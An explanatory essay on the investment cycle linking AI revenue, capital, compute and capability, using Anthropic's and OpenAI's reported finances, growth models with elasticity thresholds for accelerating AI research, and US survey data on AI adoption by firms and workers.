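# Feedback loops between AI investment, deployment and capability progress, and what could break them

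## What the investment cycle is and where the argument comes from

Companies that train advanced AI models sell access to them. They spend much of what they earn, along with larger sums from investors, on computing power for the next models. If those models are better, the companies sell more and can spend more again. In this investment cycle, AI capability leads to use, use leads to revenue and expectations, and these lead to investment that produces more capability. How long the fast progress of recent years can last depends partly on how well the cycle works, since a process that funds itself has different limits from one that depends on outside money.

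The cycle has five links.

1. Capability to use: a model that can do more tasks, or do them more reliably, attracts more users and more work from each of them.
2. Use to revenue and expectations: customers pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model handles, and their growing use changes what investors expect the business to earn later.
3. Revenue and expectations to capital: the company keeps some of its cash and raises more by selling shares or borrowing.
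4. Capital to compute and research: the money buys or rents chips, data-centre space and electricity, and it pays researchers.
5. Compute and research to capability: more computation and better methods yield a stronger model.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. A better model may attract few new buyers, and a company with plenty of money may wait years for a power connection.

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI developer Anthropic, is an example of one full pass through the cycle. Anthropic released it to the general public in May 2025, and by February 2026 its run rate had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of January. A run rate is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so Claude Code was bringing in a little over $200 million a month. Anthropic gave the figure when it announced that it had raised $30 billion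 at a valuation of $380 billion. The money would go to research, product development and infrastructure, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which describes the prospectus the company filed in October before listing its shares.

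New models followed, though the return to the first link was uneven. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% above the second quarter, and considers this a slowdown. He attributes it partly to users disliking several new Claude models while being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer's sales depend on how its models compare with its rivals', so it can improve its models and still fall behind them.

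### Cash in hand and money on expectation

Deployment raises investment in two ways. Sales bring in cash that the company can reinvest, and they change investors' expectations of later returns. Free cash flow helps to separate the two effects. It is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion and it spends $130 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is minus $30 billion, and it must cover the gap from savings, loans or new shares. It may still report a profit that year, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is used.

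Much of the capex behind a model does not appear in the accounts of the company that trains it, because frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. The main owners of the computing equipment are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Some hyperscalers also own part of their customers. Hindustan Times points out that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

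Anthropic's accounts show roughly how much of its money comes from the business and how much from investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that figure for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the same six months at $3.9 billion and counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. At that rate of cash flow, Anthropic would need about 17 years to generate the $131 billion. The rate is rising, since Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, but for now investors acting on their expectations supply far more of the money than customers do.

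The prospectus shows, in dollars, how much a change in beliefs about Anthropic's value affected its accounts. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The notes gained value mainly because the company's valuation had risen. The operating loss was $693 million.

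Expectations can run ahead of sales because the price of a share depends on all later profits. In the simplest textbook model, a business that will pay out c next year, with payments growing at rate g forever, is worth V = c / (r − g) to an investor who requires a yearly return of r. With r at 10% and g at 6%, the business is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their estimate of g to 4%, it is worth less than 17 times that payment, a fall of a third, even if no customer has cancelled.

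Anthropic's valuation in February was about 27 times its revenue run rate of $14 billion. Reports in October put its value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, or 22 to 30 times annualized third-quarter revenue, so the valuation rose roughly in step with sales. A multiple that high depends on years of future growth, and it could halve much faster than revenue could. Spending would adjust more slowly. The Indian Express notes in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much customers will use.

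### From steam engines to OpenAI

The idea that a technology and its uses push each other forward is older than the AI industry. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, asked why a few inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor seem to drive whole eras of growth. They answered that many industries use a general purpose technology as an input, that it keeps improving, and that each improvement makes the users' own research more productive. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower in the United States at the turn of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930. Besides making power cheaper, they freed factories from having to group machines around belts and shafts, so engineers could redesign the whole flow of work.

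In the formal model, an industry that uses the general technology takes the technology's quality z and price w as given, and chooses its own technical level T to maximise π(w, z, T) − C(T), its payoff minus its research cost. The central assumption is that ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, meaning that a dollar of the industry's own research earns more when the general technology is better. A rise in z therefore leads the industry to choose a higher T. The producer of the general technology chooses z to maximise its profit margin times its sales to all the using industries, minus its own research cost. A higher T raises those sales, so the producer chooses a higher z. The process stops when neither side would gain from a further increase, so this feedback does not by itself imply accelerating growth.

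Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that, under fairly general assumptions, this resting point is below the best one for society. Each side bears the full cost of its research but receives only part of the benefit, so both innovate "too little, too late". The present worry is the opposite, that companies are building too many data centres. The difference comes from how the investment is financed. In the model, the producer improves its technology because improvement is profitable, and nobody has to raise the money first. The AI argument adds outside investors who pay in advance, which makes overshooting possible.

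Paying in advance may be unavoidable. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a later model by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, each new general purpose technology first needs investment in equipment and skills that fit it. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until enough of these are in place, and only then do the gains come. If AI follows the same pattern, someone has to fund years of investment before the gains arrive, relying on a forecast that they will.

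The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for a halt to developing smarter-than-human general AI. In it, he describes a "hype-plus-reality feedback loop" of success and investment in AI, which he ranks as the slowest in a series of cycles.

| Cycle | Time for one turn | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: success brings investment, which brings better hardware | Years | Hardware development |
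| Model development: people lead research with AI assistance | 1–2 years | Complexity of training runs |
| Data generation: AI systems produce training data | Months | Checking the quality of the data |
| Tool development: AI systems build their own tools | Days to weeks | Fitting the software together |
| Network self-improvement: groups of AI systems devise ways of working together | Hours to weeks | Speed at which the models run |
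| Recursive improvement: very advanced AI systems improve themselves | Unknown | Unknown |

These timescales are Aguirre's judgements, not measurements, and the lower rows were speculative when he wrote. The ordering is still useful because it separates the cycle that needs new buildings from those that need only software.

OpenAI describes its own growth as an investment cycle. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), argues that more compute leads to better models, which bring adoption and revenue, and that the revenue pays for more compute. "The cycle compounds," she concludes. As evidence, she reports that OpenAI's compute, measured by the electric power of the data centres it used, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, annual recurring revenue, a form of run rate,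 grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion, which is close to $10 billion per gigawatt in each year.

The match is striking, but it is weak evidence about cause. Friar believes that compute limited sales and that more of it would have brought faster growth. The data fit equally well if strong sales persuaded investors to pay for compute, or if better models raised both. Three data points from a company that needs to raise money are not enough to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI has since been more careful about where the money comes from. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships as separate sources of support.

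Tom's Hardware responded to Friar's post with the common objection that the AI market is partly a circular economy, in which one company's investment funds the next and comparatively little revenue comes from outside. Anthropic's prospectus weakens that objection for at least one developer. The Indian Express reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. These figures don't show whether its suppliers will recover what they have spent on buildings and chips.

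### The faster cycle inside AI research

The investment cycle is often confused with a second feedback loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make a model more capable, and the more capable model helps find still better algorithms, without any customer having to pay. In the economic loop, capability raises output, which pays for compute, which raises capability. Output here can mean a country's production or a single AI company's revenue. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

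AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model, inference compute runs the finished model for customers or the developer's own staff, and experimental compute goes into research runs that do not themselves yield a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. People who say that sales pay for "the next training run" are therefore using shorthand for a much larger research bill.

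Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the text prediction of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both the number of chips and the efficiency multiplies effective compute by nine. The investment cycle mainly raises the number of chips, and the research cycle mainly raises efficiency.

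They affect each other in several ways. Revenue pays for experimental compute and for the inference compute that runs AI research assistants. The influence also runs the other way. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves its customers and cut the cost of serving them by 20%, which lets the same budget serve 25% more work. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, adds that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each human workday in mid-August. Both figures are the company's own, and the second measures activity, which may not have produced much progress.

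The research cycle also gives investors a reason to invest. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", AI that improves AI, the core of its business plan. The two cycles help each other but also compete for equipment, because chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Research could also speed up without revenue doing so. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at the wider range of work that customers pay for.

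### Stocks, flows and elasticities

Measuring the cycle requires distinguishing stocks from flows. A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the chips a company has installed or the cash it holds. A flow is a quantity per period, such as a year's revenue or capex. Flows change stocks, often with a delay. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and each year it buys 50,000 and retires 20,000. If it halves its purchases, its stock still grows by 5,000 in the following year. Computing power can therefore keep rising for a while after investment falls sharply, though more slowly.

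The strength of a link is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of revenue to compute were 0.5, increasing compute by 1% would raise revenue by about 0.5%, and doubling compute would raise it by about 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). Whether the whole cycle speeds up depends on how the elasticities of its links combine.

In practice, the hard part is holding the other inputs fixed. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold and its revenue about tenfold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives 1.02, but this is not an elasticity, because OpenAI also improved its models and added new products and ways of charging for them over the same period. Estimating the elasticity would require knowing how much the company would have sold with the same models and products but less compute,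 which its published totals do not show.

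## How strong the cycle must be before growth speeds up

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose that 1% more training compute makes a model 0.5% more capable on some scale, and that 1% more capability brings in 1.4% more revenue. Then 1% more training compute brings in about 0.7% more revenue, because 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. If the developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on new chips, this chain becomes a loop with a strength of 0.7.

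Because the links multiply, one link close to zero weakens the whole loop, however strong the others are. The product also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, provided that both links use the same one. This is useful because there is no agreed scale for AI capability. If a second researcher squares every capability score, 1% more compute raises capability by 1% instead of 0.5%, but 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.7% instead of 1.4%, so the product is still 0.7.

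The critical value is 1. Below 1, a 1% larger stock of compute raises the amount of compute bought each year by less than 1%, so the percentage growth rate falls as the stock grows. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. Above 1, the growth rate rises as the stock grows, without any outside boost. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

### One loop, worked through

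Take a developer that spends a fixed share of its output Y on chips, so that its stock of training compute T grows in proportion to Y. Output varies as capability C to the power a, and capability varies as T to the power b:

dT/dt ∝ Y, Y ∝ C^a, C ∝ T^b

For a power function, the exponent is the elasticity, so the loop's strength is ab. Substituting gives dT/dt = kT^(ab), where the constant k contains the share of output spent on chips and the price of compute. Dividing both sides by T gives the growth rate:

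g = kT^(ab − 1)

Each doubling of T therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(ab − 1). At ab = 0.5 that factor is 0.71, so the growth rate falls by 29% with each doubling. At ab = 1.2 the factor is 1.15, so the growth rate rises by 15%. These values of ab, like all the values in the worked examples here, are illustrative, not measured.

If compute in both cases starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the two soon diverge. At ab = 0.5, the developer has 36 times its original compute after ten years, compared with about 22,000 times if growth had stayed at its initial rate. At ab = 1.2, the first doubling takes about eight months, and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five years, at which point the formula gives infinite compute.

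Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. He says researchers expect the formula to stop matching reality before that point, but that it can still be useful if it describes a long stretch of growth first.

### What a weaker loop still does

The calculation so far excludes progress from outside the loop, but AI methods improve partly through research that the developer's own sales do not pay for. If algorithmic efficiency A grows at a steady rate g_A regardless of what the developer earns, capability depends on effective compute, A × T, and the equation for compute becomes dT/dt = k(AT)^(ab).

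Better algorithms now push the growth rate of compute up, while the growing stock pulls it down. The growth rate g_T settles where the two effects cancel:

ab · g_A = (1 − ab) · g_T

Compute then grows at ab/(1 − ab) times g_A. Effective compute grows at g_A + g_T, which comes to:

g_A / (1 − ab)

With compute held fixed, effective compute would grow only at g_A. The loop multiplies this outside progress by 1/(1 − ab). At ab = 0.5 the multiplier is 2, so outside improvement of 10% a year becomes 20%. At ab = 0.8 the multiplier is 5, and the same improvement becomes 50%. The multiplier is the sum of a series. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises output by ab per cent, which in time raises compute by the same percentage, which raises output by a further (ab)² per cent, and so on.

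A loop below the threshold can thus make progress several times faster than it would otherwise be, but it can't keep up that pace once outside improvement ends. A self-sustaining loop could explain the fast, parallel rise of OpenAI's compute and revenue, but so could a loop of strength 0.5 if algorithms were improving quickly and investors were adding money.

The multiplier also takes time to build up. Near the settled growth rate, the remaining gap halves every ln 2/(ab · g_A) years. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate in which the efficiency of basic model training triples each year. At that pace, with ab = 0.5, half the gap closes in about 15 months. If algorithms improved by only 10% a year, closing half the gap would take almost 14 years.

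The derivation leaves out two things that data centre owners have to consider. One is depreciation. If the developer retires a fraction δ of its chips each year, the growth rate becomes kT^(ab − 1) − δ. If ab = 0.5, purchases start at 100% of the stock per year, and retirements are 20% per year, growth stops once the stock reaches 25 times its original size, because purchases then only replace retired chips.

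Depreciation can also stop a strong loop from producing growth. At ab = 1.2, a developer that adds 10% to its stock through purchases each year and retires 20% will shrink. Its purchases would match its retirements only if its stock were 32 times as large. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) likewise conclude that, for capital in general, reinvestment leads to runaway growth only if its exponent exceeds 1 and the stock starts above a critical level.

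The other omission is the falling price of chips per unit of computation, which helps the developer because a constant budget buys more each year. The loop amplifies a steady fall in prices as it would any other outside improvement. If algorithms don't improve and prices fall by 20% a year, a loop of strength 0.5 settles at 40% annual growth in compute.

### Adding research, data and experiments

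A developer also spends money on experiments, on data and on running AI systems that help its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine all of these into one condition, with five stocks that accumulate: algorithmic efficiency (A), training compute (T), data (D), experimental compute (E) and inference compute used for research (K). The condition depends on eight elasticities. Here e(Y, C) is the elasticity of output to capability, and Ȧ is the pace at which algorithmic efficiency improves.

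| Elasticity | What rises | When this is 1% higher | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(Ȧ, A) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Existing algorithmic efficiency | 0.2 |
| e(Ȧ, C) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | AI capability | 0.4 |
| e(Ȧ, E) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Experimental compute | 0.4 |
| e(Ȧ, K) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Inference compute for research | 0.2 |
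| e(C, A) | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency | 1 |
| e(C, T) | AI capability | Training compute | 1 |
| e(C, D) | AI capability | Data | 0.2 |
| e(Y, C) | Output | AI capability | 0.3 |

Self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency requires the following sum to exceed 1:

e(Ȧ, C) · e(C, A) / [1 − e(Ȧ, A)]

\+ e(Y, C) · [e(C, T) + e(C, D)]

\+ e(Y, C) · e(C, A) · [e(Ȧ, E) + e(Ȧ, K)] / [1 − e(Ȧ, A)]

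The top line is the core research loop, which contributes 0.4 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.5 with the values in the table. The divisor accounts for the effect of past discoveries on later ones and has the same form as the multiplier above. If e(Ȧ, A) is positive, earlier work helps later work and strengthens the loop. If ideas become so hard to find that e(Ȧ, A) is negative, the divisor exceeds 1 and the loop weakens. Cunningham and colleagues note that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They therefore reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Even fully automated research can slow down if each discovery makes the next one hard enough to find.

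The middle line covers training compute and data. Capability raises output, output pays for more of both, and these raise capability. In the example, this contributes 0.3 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.36. The divisor does not appear because the path does not go through algorithmic efficiency. Without the data term, this is the single loop derived earlier, with e(Y, C) as a and e(C, T) as b.

The line at the bottom describes what happens when output pays for research computing. The money buys experiments and AI research assistants, which speed up algorithmic improvement. Better algorithms raise capability, which raises output. In the example, this loop contributes 1 × 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.8, or about 0.23.

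The sum is about 1.09, just over the threshold, although no line contributes more than 0.5. If e(Y, C), the response of output to capability, falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the sum drops to 0.89 and the acceleration disappears, even though nothing has changed in the laboratory. In this example, the sum crosses the threshold at e(Y, C) = 0.26. Customers' willingness to pay can therefore decide whether AI research accelerates, at least where the research loop is too weak to cause acceleration alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the research loop probably is too weak at present. In their rough calculation, each added unit of capability raises research productivity by 9%, and the threshold is 15%.

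The condition assumes that neither the effect of past discoveries on later ones nor the combined loop through training compute and data exceeds 1, since either would then cause acceleration on its own and the sum would lose its meaning. It also assumes, more questionably, that additions to every kind of compute, and to data, rise one-for-one with output. Cunningham and colleagues call this "Solow-like", after the economist Robert Solow's growth model, in which a country saves and invests a constant share of its income.

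AI companies' spending does not rise one-for-one with sales. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has fallen sharply as a share of revenue, so it has grown much more slowly than sales. Much of that spending is rent for computers that serve customers, so it is only a rough guide to how fast the company adds research equipment. Still, a spending elasticity below 1 would weaken both economic lines of the condition. But when investors respond to a better model by funding several years of expansion at once, spending can rise much faster than sales.

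### When several stocks feed each other

The three-line sum is a special case of a more general result. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models an economy with several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Its test for accelerating growth uses a square table, or matrix, M, with one row and one column for each stock that accumulates. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which stock i accumulates faster when stock j is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of M exceeds 1.

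Suppose the two stocks are the quality of AI software and the quality of chip designs. A 1% improvement in either one raises its own pace of improvement by 0.5%, so neither can accelerate alone. It also raises the other's pace by 0.6%. If both are 1% better, each improves 0.5% + 0.6% = 1.1% faster, which is more than enough for acceleration. The eigenvalue is 1.1, the ratio of the gain in pace to the gain in quality when the stocks improve in the one mix that makes this ratio the same for all of them. If each stock raised the other's pace by only 0.4%, the eigenvalue would be 0.9, which is too low for acceleration.

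The two sectors need not influence each other equally. If software raises the pace of chip design by 0.9% and chip design raises the pace of software by 0.4%, the eigenvalue is again 1.1, because 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6. The product rule applies to the loop between sectors as it does within a single loop.

Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset diminishing returns to ideas in two ways, through these links between research sectors and through an economic loop in which higher output finances more research. Ord's paper contains a short derivation of how automation changes the arithmetic. The standard equation for research is:

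Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows. If AI does all the research, labour equals compute multiplied by A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, again only for illustration, automation raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1.2 even if the number of chips stays the same.

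In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The result is striking mainly because the other sectors need so little automation. It is weaker as a forecast because the simulation starts with software research fully automated, and it is disputed whether and when developers will achieve that.

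### How elasticities change

All the thresholds above apply to the loop at a single moment. Elasticities can change as the stocks grow, so a loop above 1 this year may fall below it later.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two steps whose computing costs add up, where AI can improve only one step. Each step initially accounts for half the total cost. A tenfold improvement in the AI-assisted step cuts total cost from 1 to 0.55, which raises overall efficiency by 82%. Another tenfold improvement cuts total cost only to 0.505, a further gain of 9%, and even eliminating that step's cost would only double the original efficiency. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved step's efficiency equals that step's share of total cost, which falls from 0.5 to 0.09 and then to 0.01. Progress would surge and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and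 colleagues call a "growth spurt". It would pick up again only if AI began to improve the other step.

Other techniques also have limits. For example, if software already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, better programming can at most double its speed.

The same thing can happen with the inputs to research. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. An AI system may propose a thousand changes to a model's design in an afternoon, but if testing each one takes a large training run, the pace of research depends on the compute available for tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that explosive growth in their model requires compute and research labour to be substitutes, and AI to improve faster than ideas become harder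 to find. They tried to measure how easily developers can substitute one input for the other, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. This is one of the main open questions about the research loop, and more data on researchers' pay and chip prices may not settle it. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and compute, though they admit it would be expensive.

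Bottlenecks of this kind are a reason to study the research and investment cycles together, since revenue can buy the missing compute. Training compute may be just as necessary. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic improvements work best in large models. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, further algorithmic improvements add nothing until someone invests in more training compute, however good automated researchers are at finding them.

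Elasticities can also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways that AI progress affects AI research. Greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency gets more work out of the same chips on tasks that AI already performs. As the share of automated tasks grows, each efficiency gain applies to more of the research process. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough, so the dispute is partly about whether AI automates the tasks that cause bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear.

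The time each round of the loop takes also limits growth. The equations above assume that money becomes working compute at once, but real loops move in steps. Ord gives the example of a quantity that starts at 1 and whose growth per unit of time equals its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If it grows in steps of one unit each, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is far faster than exponential growth but finite at every step. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time needed to go round the loop shrinks towards zero fast enough, and that the size of the improvement on each round hardly matters.

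He illustrates the exception with an old idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of chips in two years, and the faster chips let them make each later doubling in half the time of the one before, all future doublings fit into four years. Software that improves its own training could shorten its rounds of improvement in this way for a while. The investment cycle can shorten much less, because developers must order equipment, connect power and construct buildings. Its growth might still accelerate if the loop's strength exceeded 1, but a minimum construction time rules out the vertical climb that the continuous formula gives at ab = 1.2.

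### One company or a whole economy

The algebra is the same whether Y is a country's gross domestic product or one AI company's revenue, but the elasticities differ. Cunningham and colleagues consider the company-level effects "self-evidently already occurring" and point out that such loops could speed up capabilities without much effect on the wider economy.

A single company has advantages that an industry lacks. It can buy more chips without raising their price much, whereas developers that all try to double their purchases at once bid against one another for the same supply. It can also take customers from its rivals. For example, two developers might each have revenue of $10 billion. If one releases a better model and gains $1 billion in sales, $600 million of it from the other, its revenue rises by 10% but the industry's rises by only 2%. An elasticity estimated from the winning company's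 accounts would therefore overstate the strength of the industry's loop by a factor of five.

The link is even weaker at the national level because AI is a small part of total output. If AI accounts for 1% of a country's output and 1% more capability raises the value of AI output by 0.3%, national output rises by 0.003%. Using 0.003 instead of 0.3 in the three-line example lowers the sum from 1.09 to 0.51, nearly all of it from the core research loop. Developers can offset this for a time by attracting a growing share of the country's savings, as they have been doing, but that share has an upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that the industry will "run out of GDP" among the main arguments against acceleration.

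The national link grows stronger as AI takes over more of the economy's work. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the extreme case, in which machines do all production work, including making more machines. If output is proportional to the number of machines and a fixed share of it goes into building new ones, the loop's strength is exactly 1. The economy then grows at a constant rate even if its workforce doesn't grow, and every improvement in the machines raises that rate.

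Nobody has yet established whether the real loops are strong enough to speed up growth. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop and leave the economic ones to later work. Estimating those would require five more elasticities: those of output with respect to capability, of capability with respect to training compute and to data, and of algorithmic improvement with respect to experimental compute and to inference compute. Full simulations such as Epoch AI's GATE model have to use assumed values for links of this kind.

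The response of output to capability may be the hardest to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence for whole economies. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies have revenue figures, but investors fund most of the spending based on their expectations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore propose treating Y as a company's whole budget, including the money it raises, and ask for data on how the cost of raising that money changes when the company's models improve.

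## Adoption: who uses AI and what they gain

A better model raises sales only if more people start using it or existing users give it more work. Most surveys measure breadth of use, the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Depth of use, the amount of work each user gives it, matters at least as much to a company that charges by how much text its models process.

AI has gained users faster than the personal computer did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. These counts are a poor guide to revenue, since a weekly user may ask only one question on a free account.

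### Why better models take time to spread

Unreliability is one cause of delay. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any step spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only about 60% of these tasks correctly, so somebody has to check everything it produces. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a whole class of work worth delegating, but customers may see little reason to pay until then. Progress is also uneven across tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer work.

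Even a reliable model needs access to a firm's records and software, and managers must decide who answers for its mistakes. The larger gains often require the firm to change how it works, as factories did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. Firms that adopt a general purpose technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and redesigned products. This spending builds a valuable asset, but most of it is never recorded as one in the accounts. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building the asset and too high later, when the asset contributes to output but isn't counted as an input. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

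For example, a firm with 100 employees might assign 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI for a year. Its measured output falls by 10%. If all 100 can then produce 15% more than before, the firm makes up the lost output in eight months. But a firm wasting its money on AI would show the same dip in the first year, so an outside observer would have difficulty distinguishing the two.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

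The most closely watched measure of AI adoption among American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the two versions. Under the old question, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10%. Under the new one, it was about 18% at the end of 2025. Most of that apparent doubling came from the change in wording. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159%, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

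On the new question, adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. The consultancy's chart starts a separate line where the Bureau reworded its question, so some of this increase may also come from the new wording.

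Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) plotted the Bureau's October release by firm size, averaging six surveys. AI was used by 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Rates for firms of every size have climbed steadily since the Bureau changed its question, although a chart from September 2025 had seemed to show corporate adoption slowing.

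Other surveys from the same months give very different totals.

| What the figure measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | November 2025 | 12% |
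| Employees whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Employees whose firm uses large language models, according to executives | November 2025 | 54% |

Allen thinks that most of the disagreement between adoption estimates comes from differences in who gets counted. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. In a hypothetical economy with 99 firms of 10 people and one firm of 990, if the large firm and ten of the small ones adopt AI, 11% of firms use it, but those firms employ 55% of workers. If half of their staff use AI themselves, a survey of workers would give 28%, and all three figures would be correct.

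This cannot be the whole explanation, however. Weighting the Census Bureau's own answers by employment raises its figure by 14 points, to the 32% in the table, which comes from the Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). That is still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census Bureau may report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report that their firms are using AI. Allen adds that executives are more optimistic than their staff, citing *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which found that senior leaders expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do.

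Estimates of AI use among small businesses depend heavily on which businesses are surveyed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that 66% use AI, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Goldman Sachs found 86% among 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for small firms, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most. Only 15% of the graduates surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

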